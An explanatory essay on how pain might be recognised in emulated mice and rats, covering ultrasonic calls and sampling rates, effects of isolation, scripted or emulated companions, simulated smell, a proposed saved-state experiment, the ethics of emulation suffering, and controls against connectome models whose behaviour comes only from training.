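A digital recording stores sound as a series of measurements called samples. It needs more than two samples for each vibration, so the highest pitch it can record is just under half the number of samples per second. Audio software commonly uses 48,000 samples a second (48 kHz), which limits recordings to pitches below 24 kHz. This is enough for people, who hear up to about 20 kHz, and for the base pitch of a mouse's squeak. But it loses all 50-kHz calls and any 22-kHz calls pitched above the limit, since the range of 22-kHz calls extends to 32 kHz.

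Recording a call at 80 kHz requires more than 160,000 samples a second. Zhao, Ziobro and colleagues (2021), in *Sex- and context-dependent effects of acute isolation*, recorded mice at 250,000 samples a second, enough for sounds up to 125 kHz.

A call can turn into a different sound if the sampling rate is too low. If a program samples a 50-kHz tone at 48 kHz without first filtering out the high frequencies, the samples are the same as those of a 2-kHz tone (50 minus 48). A rat's friendly call would come out as a whistle that people can hear, and an observer might mistake it for a cry of pain.

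The simulated body updates far too slowly to produce these sounds. A physics engine typically updates a body every 0.1 to 2 milliseconds, or 500 to 10,000 times a second. Even at 10,000 updates a second, it can only represent vibrations below 5 kHz. The brain and body of Eon's fly exchange information every 15 milliseconds, so a short 50-kHz call could start and finish between two exchanges.

Running the whole body at 160,000 steps a second would take 16 to 320 times as much computing, and the rat would still make no sound, because a rodent's whistle comes from a jet of air inside the larynx. Engines of this kind mainly calculate how solid parts move and touch.

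The practical solution is a separate vocal model. The brain's commands to the breathing muscles and larynx change much more slowly than the sound wave, so the vocal model could sample them perhaps a thousand times a second. It would use them to calculate the speed and length of the air jet, and then the pitch of the call. A synthesiser could then generate the sound at 250 kHz for people to analyse. For a simulated listener, the builders could skip the sound wave and send the pitch, loudness and timing directly to the neurons of its ear.

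The builders would need to check the vocal model against recordings of living animals. A 10% error in frequency could raise a short call from 32 kHz, the top of the range for 22-kHz calls, to just over 35 kHz, where an observer would count it as a friendly 50-kHz call.

### Which signals would survive

The ratings in this table assume that the emulation is faithful, has a working body and voice, and is of an adult that grew up with others. They are judgements based on evidence from living animals, and the last column shows how good that evidence is.

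| Signal | In a solitary emulation | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 22-kHz calls | Weakened | Lone rats call less near a predator, though most still call after strong shocks | Moderate for predators, weak for pain |
| Short 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls | Likely to remain | Healthy rats make many of both when alone | Moderate |
| Squeaks | Likely to remain | Lone rats cry out when shocked or squeezed | Strong for sudden pain |
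| Partner-evoked calls of mice | Impossible, unless the mouse has learned to expect a partner | Another mouse, or its scent, normally has to start them | Moderate |
| Transferred pain | Impossible | There is no bystander | Certain, by definition |
| Primate screams | Weakened | There is no attacker to provoke them and no ally to recruit | Weak |
| Scratching | Likely to remain | Itching needs no company, but scratching caused by rivals and fights would disappear | Moderate |

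The squeak is the most dependable of these signs, but it mainly indicates sudden pain. Lasting pain in a solitary animal would be much harder to recognise. The animal's short calls might become less frequent, as they did in Yu's rats, but an observer would need to know its baseline call rate to notice the drop.

Signs of pain that don't depend on other animals would still be useful when an emulated animal is kept alone. *A Trouble Shared Is a Trouble Halved* reports that mice injected with formalin reacted to the pain as much when they were alone as when they were beside an uninjured partner. Some behaviour can be easier to interpret when the animal is alone. *Pain-Associated Tube Isolation Behaviors of Mice in Nonsocial and Social Contexts*, a conference poster by Morgan, Roberts Nouel and colleagues, describes mice that could hide in plastic tubes. When they were alone, mice of both sexes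 hid more after a formalin injection than after a harmless one. With two uninjured littermates present, injured males still hid, but injured females spent significantly less time in the tubes. An observer who relied on hiding would therefore be more likely to miss a female's pain when she had company.

### Does being alone make pain worse?

A short time alone seems to dull pain. Han, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Brief Isolation Changes Nociceptive Behaviors and Compromises Drug Tests in Mice*, tested mice alone, with cage mates or with strangers. The lone mice tolerated more pressure and heat than either other group. They also left more droppings, a common sign of stress, than grouped mice did during two hours in the test chamber.

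Drugs that block opioids, oxytocin or serotonin weakened this effect, but did not significantly affect mice tested with their cage mates. Being alone therefore seems to stress a mouse, which makes its body release its own painkillers. An emulation that copied a mouse's wiring but left out these chemicals would probably not show the effect.

Several weeks alone often have the opposite effect. In *Sex Differences in the Effects of Early Life Stressors*, Singhal, Li and colleagues (2025) kept 24 young rats alone for 29 days while their former cage mates lived in threes. The researchers then pressed on each rat's back, calf and paw until it reacted. The rats that had lived alone reacted at lower pressures, by an average of 0.87 standard deviations, a large difference. Holding other rats in a narrow tube for an hour a day over 12 days had a somewhat larger effect (1.20).

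The isolated rats then rejoined their cage mates. Five weeks later, the difference had shrunk to 0.33 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. Company may have helped them recover, but no rats stayed alone for comparison, so they may have recovered just by getting older.

Tests with heat gave similar results. Marghoob and Ghorbani Yekta (2026), in *Sex-dependent effects of short- and long-term social isolation*, put rats on a plate at 50 °C and timed how long they took to lick their paws or jump. Rats that had spent 25 or 50 days alone reacted sooner than rats that had lived in groups. Each group had only seven rats, and those isolated for longer had also been younger when isolation began, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of age and time alone. *Analysis of the influences of social isolation on cognition* reports that adult male mice also reacted sooner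 to heat after two months alone. In both experiments, the isolated animals were generally more active, which might have made them react sooner even if the heat hurt no more than usual.

Other experiments had different results. Pitzer, Kuner and Tappe-Theodor (2016), in *Voluntary and evoked behavioral correlates in inflammatory pain conditions*, housed male mice alone or in threes for two weeks, then injected some of them with complete Freund's adjuvant. Over the next nine days, housing made little difference to how sensitive the inflamed paws were to touch and heat, or to how quickly the mice's gait recovered.

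However, each group in this test had only six mice. The injured mice housed together had only other injured mice for company, so the experiment did not test the effect of a healthy companion. The inflamed mice that lived in threes had gained weight by the sixth day, but those that lived alone did not gain significantly in nine days. In some other experiments, mice reared alone from weaning were less sensitive to brief pain than mice reared in groups.

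The length of isolation explains part of this pattern. Stress from a short separation can suppress pain, while stress over several weeks can make the nervous system more sensitive. But the mice reared alone don't fit this explanation, so age, species and the kind of pain probably matter too.

### Anxiety after isolation

Isolation during adolescence makes male rodents more anxious on average, but its effect on females is less certain. *Social isolation during adolescence causes increased generalised anxiety-like behaviour in male rats* (Manojlović, Milosavljević and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 earlier studies of rodents kept alone for at least two weeks. Researchers usually measure anxiety by how long an animal stays in exposed places, such as the middle of an open arena. Isolated males scored 0.72 standard deviations higher for anxiety than males kept with company, while the difference in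 females was not statistically significant.

The team then kept rats alone for six weeks. Isolated males spent 44% less time in the middle of the arena than grouped males, and females again showed no clear change. But the researchers handled the grouped rats three times a week and mostly left the isolated ones undisturbed until the week before testing. Some of the isolated males' anxiety may therefore have come from being less used to people.

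Results in adults also vary. *Social Isolation Stress Induces Anxious-Depressive-Like Behavior and Alterations of Neuroplasticity-Related Genes* reports that adult male mice avoided the middle of an arena after four weeks alone. Yet the males that became sensitive to heat after two months alone were no more anxious than others. In Marghoob and Ghorbani Yekta's experiment, females kept alone seemed more anxious than grouped females after 25 days but less anxious after 50.

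In that experiment, isolated rats of both sexes also groomed themselves more. If an emulated rat kept alone starts grooming more, an observer should consider isolation as a cause before concluding that its skin hurts.

### Calling after isolation

Rats that live alone still call. Olszyński and colleagues counted calls during rats' first ten minutes in an empty cage, before playing any recordings. Rats that had lived alone for about a month averaged 88 calls, and rats that had lived in pairs averaged 49. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Most of the calls were around 50 kHz, so an observer who associates that pitch with pleasure might think the isolated rats were happier.

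How isolation affects a rat's later calls depends on whom the rat meets. According to *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats*, earlier researchers found that isolated rats made more 50-kHz calls when they played or people tickled them. Isolated males made fewer of these calls to a sexually receptive female, and more 22-kHz calls when they faced an aggressive male.

Zhao and colleagues kept some mice alone for three days, then put an unfamiliar mouse of the same or the opposite sex into each one's cage for half an hour. When both mice were female, the pair made an average of 1,441 calls if the resident had been alone and 369 if she had lived with her sisters. Isolation did not significantly change the number of calls when the resident was male.

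Screven and Dent (2019), in *Social isolation produces no effect on ultrasonic vocalization production*, found no such effect in 24 female mice of another strain. They recorded each female separately, so they knew which mouse made each call. Zhao and colleagues counted the calls of both mice together, so some of the extra calls may have come from the visitors. Residents that had been alone spent more time sniffing, following and chasing their visitors, and the visitors may have called in response.

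### Losing the comfort of company

A solitary animal also loses social buffering, the reduction in fear, stress or pain that company can bring. *The Social Modulation of Pain*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which mice writhed less when a female cage mate, but not a stranger, approached them. Contact with siblings, but not with strangers, also made mice less sensitive to pain.

A cage mate can provide care that an injured animal cannot give itself. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) injected melittin, a painful substance from bee venom, into the back of a mouse's neck, where the mouse could not lick. Its cage mate groomed it and licked the injured spot, mostly within the first 15 minutes. The cage mate did less of both when the injection included a local anaesthetic, so it was responding to the effects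 of the pain and not only to the wound.

After half an hour, both mice had lower levels of the stress hormone corticosterone in pairs with more grooming and licking. The care may have calmed the injured mouse, but a less distressed mouse may also be easier to groom. The evidence for a calming effect is stronger for the cage mate, whose corticosterone level was higher when a transparent divider kept the two mice apart than when it could touch the injured mouse.

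Such care resembles the ordinary social life of wild rats. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* describes colonies that may exceed 150 animals. Rats groom one another in hard-to-reach places such as the face and neck, and adults huddle even when warm. An emulated rat living alone would lose all of this, although a virtual injury to its neck might still hurt.

However, company does not always reduce pain, as the formalin experiment with uninjured partners showed. Le Moëne and Larsson (2024), in *Social Avoidance of Mice in Pain in Naturalistic Conditions*, note that buffering works best between animals that have lived together for several days, but they found social avoidance in their own study. *Social Behavior and Neurogenesis*, a 2026 review, concludes that the effect varies with the kind of stress, its timing and the company.

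### Fewer signs and possibly more distress

Housing an emulated animal alone can remove some signs of distress and may also cause distress. An emulated rat with a sore paw might give few alarm calls because no other rat is present, even as weeks of isolation make the paw more painful. An observer could then think it was better off than a rat kept with others when it was worse off.

The signals an emulated animal still gives when kept alone may come from loneliness instead of injury, and a virtual painkiller might reduce signals from either cause. Morphine reduced the calls of isolated infant macaques, and *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* reports the same effect in infant guinea pigs. A low dose cut the guinea pigs' distress calls to about 6% of the usual number, while naloxone raised them by 52%.

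Emulated animals could be more isolated than the animals in these experiments. Manojlović's isolated rats could still smell and hear other rats, whereas an emulated rat might have no sign of other rats. Isolation might affect a crude emulation less, because it would lack the hormones and slow brain changes through which isolation acts. But a crude emulation would also be a poor guide to how a living animal shows pain.

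A laboratory could limit the time an emulation spends alone by restarting it from a saved copy, since only time inside the simulation should matter. This would not help if the original animal had lived alone before the scan. *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, a 2026 review, warns that changes caused by isolation may outlast it and become the animal's new baseline. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports lasting effects on how mice respond to others in distress. Every copy made from such a scan could begin with these effects, even if the laboratory gave it company from the start.

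## What could a scripted companion add?

An observer could add a scripted companion to check whether an emulated rat had been quiet only because it had no other rat to call to. But a scripted rat cannot serve as the bystander in a test of transferred pain, in which a researcher tests the bystander's paws, because a programmer decides in advance how it reacts to another animal's pain. Among simulated companions, only a second emulation could react in its own way, and it might then suffer too.

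These are inferences from living animals and from existing simulations of flies, rats and mice.

### Six kinds of company

The easiest way for builders to give an emulated animal company is to feed a recorded call or an odour into its simulated senses. Recorded calls can make living rats freeze, approach or call back, but a recording cannot respond to anything the emulated animal does.

A companion running a fixed script adds a second moving body to the simulation. Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, put two simulated flies in one arena. The first walked in a preset circle, and the second followed it using a connectome-based model of the fly's visual system. Because the first fly's path was preset, it would not have responded if the second had fallen over.

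Other scripted animals react to each other. Hellwich, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Photogrammetric 3D Model-Based Animal Behavior Classification*, programmed two simulated mice that run, rear and sometimes meet. The program starts each meeting at random. One mouse heads for the other, and once their noses are close, they stay together for a fixed time and then separate. The researchers wrote the code in about ten weeks with ChatGPT, so such a companion need not take long to build. They built the mice to test software that recognises behaviour on video and gave them no rules about pain, so if one mouse limped, the other would still approach it on the same schedule.

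A trained controller learns its reactions from recordings. Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, trained simulated animals on the tracks of two male flies, or two male newts, pursuing a female. Although the tracks contain only positions on a flat surface, none of the trained controllers reproduced how long the real flies' chases lasted. A controller for a mouse's companion would need recordings of mice meeting injured cage mates, including every sound or movement it should respond to. It would also need a simulated body, and *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system for training such controllers, includes a simulated whole rat but only the forelimb of a mouse.

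The hardware needed for a second emulation depends on the species. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one reprogrammable chip, so a second fly might need only one more chip. A second mouse would need far more hardware.

The last option is a living animal that interacts with the emulation through an interface. Part of the technology exists. Fujii and colleagues used data from a living silkmoth that searched for the source of an odour in a virtual world with simulated smell, sight and wind. Wang-Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers could eventually copy a living fly's movements into a simulation in real time, but the simulation would have to run much faster than it does now.

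| Company | Signals it could prompt | Signals it could respond to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound or odour input | Freezing, approach and some calls | None | Recordings from living animals |
| Fixed script | Following, and calls that need only another animal's presence | None | A little programming |
| Reacting script | The same, plus calls that depend on an exchange | Those its programmer chose | More programming, and data on how real companions react |
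| Trained controller | The same, with more natural movement | Those in its training recordings | Many recordings of pairs, some with an injured animal |
| Second emulation | Potentially all | Potentially all, including signs of pain | Twice the computing, and possibly a second animal in pain |
| Linked living animal | Any that the interface can carry | Any that the interface can carry | A real animal's welfare, and an emulation that runs in real time |

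### Why a script cannot be a bystander

Suppose a programmer scripts a mouse to withdraw its paw at a force of 1 gram, and to lower that threshold to 0.6 grams after it hears ten squeaks from the emulated mouse. A researcher who measures 0.6 grams learns only that the emulated mouse squeaked at least ten times, which a simple counter would also have shown. If the emulated mouse were in pain but silent, the scripted mouse's threshold would stay at 1 gram.

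A trained controller has a similar limit. If its training data came from real bystanders, it might become good at detecting the movements that make living mice sensitive. But it would be scoring behaviour the researcher could already see, so it would serve as an automatic observer and not as a second animal with its own response.

A second emulation would be different because its sensitivity would come from circuits copied from a mouse, such as the pathway from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens. Some mice do not react to an injured cage mate, however, and if the builders scanned one of these, every copy would probably fail to react too. They could avoid this by testing the living mouse before the scan.

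Researchers would also have to check that the bystander's response came from its copied wiring, which they could do by shuffling that wiring. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord in a simulated body, with no training. Hand-written rules formed the interface between the model and the body. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, but only 18% after the team shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections. The interface was the same both times, so most of the success depended on the wiring. If an emulated bystander still became sensitive after such a shuffle, the interface would be the likely cause.

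### What simulated animals can smell

Smell can carry hyperalgesia from one living mouse to another without contact. Simulated flies have a very simple sense of smell. Wang-Chen and colleagues put virtual sensors on the fly's antennae and on its maxillary palps, a pair of smaller smell organs near the mouth, to register the strength of several odours at once. Using a search strategy taken from real flies, the simulated fly got close to the source of a drifting odour plume in 9 of 100 attempts, about as often as real flies do.

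*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simulated fly in arenas with a single odour, which weakened with the square of the distance from its source. Minnick and colleagues' interface compared the odour's strength on the two sides of the fly's head and set the firing rates of its smell neurons to match. The left and right rates always added up to 240 spikes a second per pair of neurons, so the fly could detect which side the odour was stronger on but not how strong it was overall. An emulated mouse with this interface could turn towards its cage mate's bedding but could not tell whether the smell was faint or strong.

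*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rat with sight, balance, touch and a sense of its own joints. The rat cannot smell or hear, and its touch sensors are only on its paws, so a companion could squeak beside it or groom its back without activating any sensor for sound or touch. These senses are enough for studying how rats walk, which was the team's aim, but company would require several more.

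### Why builders cannot simply add the smell of pain

Programmers can add an odour to a simulated world in a few lines of code, but they need to know which odour to add. Researchers have found more than 200 airborne compounds in mouse urine but worked out the structure of only about half, according to *CD-1 mice females recognize male reproductive success via volatile organic compounds*. Nobody knows which compounds make other mice sensitive to pain.

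The answer may be a mixture of compounds rather than a single one. *Variation in mouse chemical signals is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated* explains that animals often respond to a whole mixture, and may respond differently to the same smell in different surroundings. The important change could even be a decrease in some compounds. *Partial role of volatile organic compounds in behavioural responses of mice* looked for compounds that might explain how mice distinguish the bedding of mice with cancer from that of healthy mice. Three of the candidates were scarcer in the sick mice, including two known male pheromones. The candidates explained only part of the mice's behaviour.

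A wrong guess could reverse the result. A team including the pain researcher Mogil found that male mice became less sensitive to pain near pregnant or nursing females. Compounds in the females' urine, such as n-pentyl acetate, had the same effect on their own, apparently because the smell stressed the males. If builders included such a compound in their virtual bedding, a bystander might become less sensitive to pain, and the builders might wrongly conclude that its cage mate was comfortable.

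Even if the odour were known, the builders would need a rule for when the injured mouse releases it, because the compounds in urine come from the rest of the body, which a brain emulation leaves out. The easiest rule would be to release the odour whenever the simulated nociceptors fire. But then a bystander would become sensitive even if the injured mouse's brain model did nothing with the signal, so the bystander's response would show only that someone had switched on the injury.

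Sight and sound avoid this problem because the injured animal's own brain model produces the movements and calls. Rats are more promising than mice here because Li and colleagues propose that sight matters most when rats meet briefly. Two emulated rats might therefore transfer pain without any odour, as long as the injured one flinches and the other can see it.

### Driving the smell neurons directly

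Builders could bypass the chemistry by activating the emulated animal's smell neurons directly. Minnick and colleagues did this in tests outside the body. They defined an odour as a set of five glomeruli, the small clusters where fly smell neurons of the same type meet, and drove the neurons of those clusters at 150 spikes a second.

To do this for the smell of pain, researchers would have to record from living mice as they sniffed bedding from inflamed cage mates, then bedding from healthy ones. The recordings would need to cover most of the roughly one thousand types of smell receptor in a mouse's nose. Researchers would also need to track the activity from sniff to sniff, perhaps for an hour, because mice usually spend that long with the bedding before they are tested.

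Mice also have a second smell system, the vomeronasal organ. According to *Neurobiology of Pathogen Avoidance and Mate Choice*, it detects compounds that do not evaporate, while the main system detects airborne ones. The transfer of pain seems to depend mostly on the main system, since Zhang and colleagues stopped it by destroying only that system's lining. However, a mouse that cannot smell bedding from a distance may also sniff it less closely, so that less reaches the vomeronasal organ. Researchers should therefore record from both systems. A chemical analysis could not replace the vomeronasal recordings, since *Deciphering the chemical language of inbred and wild mouse conspecific scents* reports that the responses of vomeronasal neurons did not reflect the overall chemical content of urine.

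Researchers could test the recorded pattern by stimulating the same neurons in a living mouse in clean air. If its paws became sensitive, the pattern would be enough to cause the effect. They should also record the response to bedding from inflamed mice that had received a painkiller, to avoid copying a response to the smell of illness rather than pain.

The brain model may not then process the pattern correctly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which help it learn smells. In Minnick's model, each of two very different odours activated 68% of these cells, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. The team had to weaken one class of connection to 15% of its original strength before the model responded as sparsely as a fly. A mouse emulation with a similar fault might react the same way to the smell of pain and the smell of clean bedding.

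One advantage of simulated smell is that an odour is present only if someone adds it, and it disappears completely when they turn it off. In a real laboratory, smells associated with pain can affect untreated animals, so Han and colleagues advise filtering the air, cleaning the testing room and keeping used bedding away from other mice.

### An experiment with one saved rat

Researchers could test audience effects by restarting an emulation repeatedly from one saved copy. They can't do this with a living rat, because it remembers the first session when the second begins. They usually compare different animals instead, and need many of them because rats differ so much in how often they call.

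The experiment would start with an emulated rat that has already spent time with a scripted companion, so that the companion is no longer new. The researchers save the rat, its body and its surroundings at a moment when the companion is absent. From this saved state they run six versions of the next ten minutes. In three of them, the rat receives painful input, such as activity in the nociceptors of one paw. In the other three, it receives a sham input, a light touch on the same paw. Each input is combined with one of three kinds of company:

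- no companion
- a scripted companion that approaches and responds to the rat's calls
- a scrambled companion, which repeats the scripted companion's movements and sounds in short pieces and in random order, so that they no longer respond to the rat

The researchers count long 22-kHz calls. The table uses invented figures to show some possible results. Each cell lists the number of calls with no companion, with the scripted companion and with the scrambled one.

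| Painful input | Sham input | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The rat calls about the injury only when a companion responds |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0, 0, 0 | The injury makes the rat call whether or not it has company |
| 0, 30, 0 | 0, 30, 0 | The companion prompts the calls, and the injury adds nothing |
| 0, 30, 30 | 0, 0, 0 | Anything that moves and makes rat-like sounds is enough of an audience |
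| 30, 10, 30 | 0, 0, 0 | A responsive companion calms or distracts the rat |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The painful input has no effect, the rat does not give this call, or its voice does not work |

The first result would be clear evidence of an audience effect, and researchers could then infer little about whether this rat is injured from its silence when alone. After the second result, its silence would be much more informative. The sham runs are essential because living rats call when they lose a companion, and an emulated rat might do the same in the runs without one. Such calls would appear after both inputs, so the researchers could subtract them.

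Scrambling stops the companion both from responding and from moving like a rat. If the scrambled companion had less effect than the scripted one, the researchers could add a version that replays the scripted companion's behaviour from another run in its original order. Minnick and colleagues used replay to test how much their fly depended on sensory feedback. They recorded the commands to its legs during a successful run, turned the fly by 30 degrees and played the same commands again. It reached 2% of the odour sources, compared with 94% when it could respond to what it sensed.

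If the emulation contains no randomness, one run of each version is enough, because every repeat would be identical. If it does contain randomness, the researchers should run each version perhaps 20 times, as Minnick's team did with most of its tests, and use the same 20 sets of random numbers for all six versions. Even if the runs agree closely, they show only how one rat behaves, and that rat might be unusual. To learn about rats in general, the laboratory would have to scan several.

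### Creating, copying and deleting companions

Running each version 20 times would take 120 runs, 60 of them with painful input. If the emulation can suffer, each of those 60 runs could cause it pain. Restoring the saved state afterwards would remove any memory of the pain, but the pain would still have happened.

In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski considers what makes emulated minds unusually easy to harm. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, which says that one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, only the other can provide it, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulated rat's need for company fits this definition because only the laboratory can supply a companion, and the laboratory can delete that companion at any time. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel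 and Mara Garza, who argue that people who run a simulated world have "godlike powers" over its inhabitants, including the power to return to a save point, and therefore have a god's obligations.

Deleting a scripted companion would not harm the companion, which has no emulated brain, but the rat left behind might suffer from its absence. If the companion were a second emulation instead, it could be harmed too. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, creating an emulation as a bystander is like bringing a living mouse into the laboratory to be affected by another's pain, and deleting it is like killing that mouse. Pausing it and keeping the file would at least leave open the option of running it again.

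Chomanski does not conclude that creating such animals is always wrong. He imagines a genie offering to save stray kittens and puppies, which would otherwise die before they could feel anything, and give them to families as pets. Accepting would clearly be right if everyone treated animals justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoyed hurting them. In the real world, he argues, whether to accept depends on how well institutions protect the animals.

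Chomanski is sceptical of existing protections. The main animal welfare law in the United States excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, and critics say that the authorities enforce it poorly. There is also little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect experimental subjects. Emulated people might hire competing agencies to protect them, but an emulated mouse could not sign a contract. Chomanski therefore suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse, and suggests that the builders' insurers could limit the problem.

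Lawsuits would work for obvious neglect, such as leaving a social animal alone for simulated years. They would work less well for pain, because the person suing would have to show that the animal was suffering, and nobody yet knows how to read its signals.

### The case for not running the test

Chomanski cites Thomas Metzinger, who favours a ban on research into artificial consciousness because it could create enormous suffering without anyone noticing. Chomanski thinks a ban would sacrifice possible benefits and might drive the work to unscrupulous people. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) is more cautious than Chomanski but does not call for a ban. He suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

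The saved-rat experiment is hard to justify by that standard. If the emulation is too crude to suffer, we can learn little from its calls about how a faithful one would behave. If it is faithful enough to be informative, hurting it may be as bad as hurting a rat. The best argument for going ahead is that laboratories may run many emulated animals, and some could be in pain for a long time if no one knows what their silence means. This argument is strong only if the result would change how people treat the animals, for example by leading a laboratory to give painkillers to silent ones.

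Before causing any pain, a laboratory could also test the voice with the friendly calls that rats make when exploring, and run the three sham versions. If the emulated rat called to a scripted companion as much after a light touch as living rats do when hurt, the call would be a poor sign of injury, and the laboratory would have little reason to run the painful versions.

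## When a simulated animal calls or stays silent, what does that show?

A lifelike call from a simulated animal may result from how its voice was trained, so it is weak evidence of pain until the builders rule that out. Silence is often even weaker evidence that the animal is not in pain. Reading the brain model's activity directly can avoid some of these problems, but only if researchers have learned from living animals what that activity means.

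### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (2026) describes the worm-and-fly model that Bing Wen Brunton's group built as a warning. The model has a roundworm's nervous system, with 302 neurons and connection strengths based on synapse counts. Its fly body has 42 motors for its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the position and movement of the legs and body. Worms have no legs, so the group fed the sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations.

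A trained network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The group trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many small changes and keeps those that score better. The score measured how closely the legs followed recordings of real flies walking. The connections in the worm's nervous system did not change.

The simulated fly walked realistically, with coordinated legs, although the model used a worm's neural network. Worms move by wriggling, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than a whole worm. Brunton's group concluded that nothing can be learned about either animal from the model. They added that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in a separate, trained network.

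The journal eLife published three reviews with the paper. The reviewers welcomed the warning but wanted more evidence. One asked the group to test the claim about random networks by replacing the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or another simple system. The same reviewer noted that the criticism applies to academic models trained this way as well as to Eon's fly.

The other two reviewers pointed out that worms and walking flies both move rhythmically, so the trained network may have used something real in the worm's wiring. One of them suspected that a worm connectome would be harder to adapt to other behaviour, such as navigating by sight. This reviewer also asked how the group could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not already known.

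The objection about rhythm is weaker than it looks, because the worm's neurons fired in cycles only when the stepping legs drove them. But nobody can be sure without a comparison to the random network. Knowing how to detect a meaningless model matters more for an emulated mouse, because its builders will connect a mouse's brain to a mouse's body, and nothing about the design will look absurd.

### A fly connectome compared with scrambled ones

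Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted. They built a controller from the fly's brain connectome and trained it to move a simulated fly, first by imitating an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They trained three other networks the same way: a rewired connectome in which each neuron kept its number of connections but not its partners, a network with entirely random connections, and an ordinary layered network.

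The table shows how far each fly's direction was off, in degrees.

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharper turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with all connections equally strong | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

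The connectome did best, but the rewired fly also walked, so an observer who saw only that a fly could walk would have learned almost nothing about its wiring. The rewired and random networks had connections of equal strength, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. On the sharper turn, that comparison reduces the connectome's lead over the rewired network from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

A model with real wiring can clearly outperform one with scrambled wiring because of how the comparison was set up. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) compared a model of the fly's visual system with a random network. The fly model seemed to learn faster, but both networks had started from settings already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the advantage disappeared. Dhiman followed only the first ten steps of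 training, so the fly model might still have done better later.

Modellers also must choose values that a connectome leaves out, such as how excitable each neuron is. They often adjust these values until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the scrambled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how much this matters in a model of how flies learn about odours. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version on a memory test, even when Liu tuned each separately, but 0.09 lower when the settings had to be consistent with measurements from living flies. At the activity levels that imaging suggests, the real-wiring model learned properly with only one of 120 settings, so the model itself was faulty. Other results were more robust, and a model of the fly's sense of direction needed the real wiring however Liu made the comparison.

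Scrambling the wiring can also distort the comparison. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that standard shuffles sent about 10% of the smell neurons' output straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real connectome. Simulated animals with these shortcuts evolved to find food better than animals with the real wiring. The difference largely disappeared when Park fixed the connections at the sensory and motor ends and shuffled only those in between.

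If researchers carelessly shuffle the connections in a simulated mouse's brain, they might likewise connect nociceptors directly to the neurons that drive the voice. The scrambled mouse would then squeak at every pinch, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that squeaking doesn't depend on the real wiring.

### Did the call come from the training?

Bhattasali and colleagues note that lifelike behaviour in simulated animals often depends on imitating recordings, and an emulated mouse may well learn its calls this way. If builders train a network to turn a mouse brain model's activity into sound, using recordings of real mice as someone pinches their tails, the squeaks will sound right even if the brain model is badly wrong.

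The timing of the squeaks could also come from the training. The pinch changes activity somewhere in the brain model, and the trained network only has to learn which change comes before a squeak. Almost any brain model that passes the signal along may contain such a change, just as the worm's neurons passed along signals from the fly's legs. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough information for such training to produce realistic behaviour. A squeak is also simpler than a walk, since the brain model only has to signal when to start.

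Several controls could expose a call that comes from the training.

| Control | Result that would cast doubt on the call |
|---|---|
| Scramble the brain model's wiring but keep the trained voice | The animal still calls when injured |
| Train a second voice on the scrambled brain, with equal effort | The second animal calls as realistically as the first |
| Replace the trained voice with a fixed, untrained rule | Calls no longer follow injuries |
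| Give a sham injury, such as a light touch | The animal calls just as much |
| Switch off the neurons that living mice need for squeaking | The squeaks continue |
| Use a painful injury that was not in the recordings | The animal stays silent when a living one would call |

The first two controls work best together. A voice trained on one brain may fail on a scrambled one only because its training didn't include that pattern of activity. If a new voice trained on the scrambled brain works just as well, the calls are little evidence of whether the original wiring is right.

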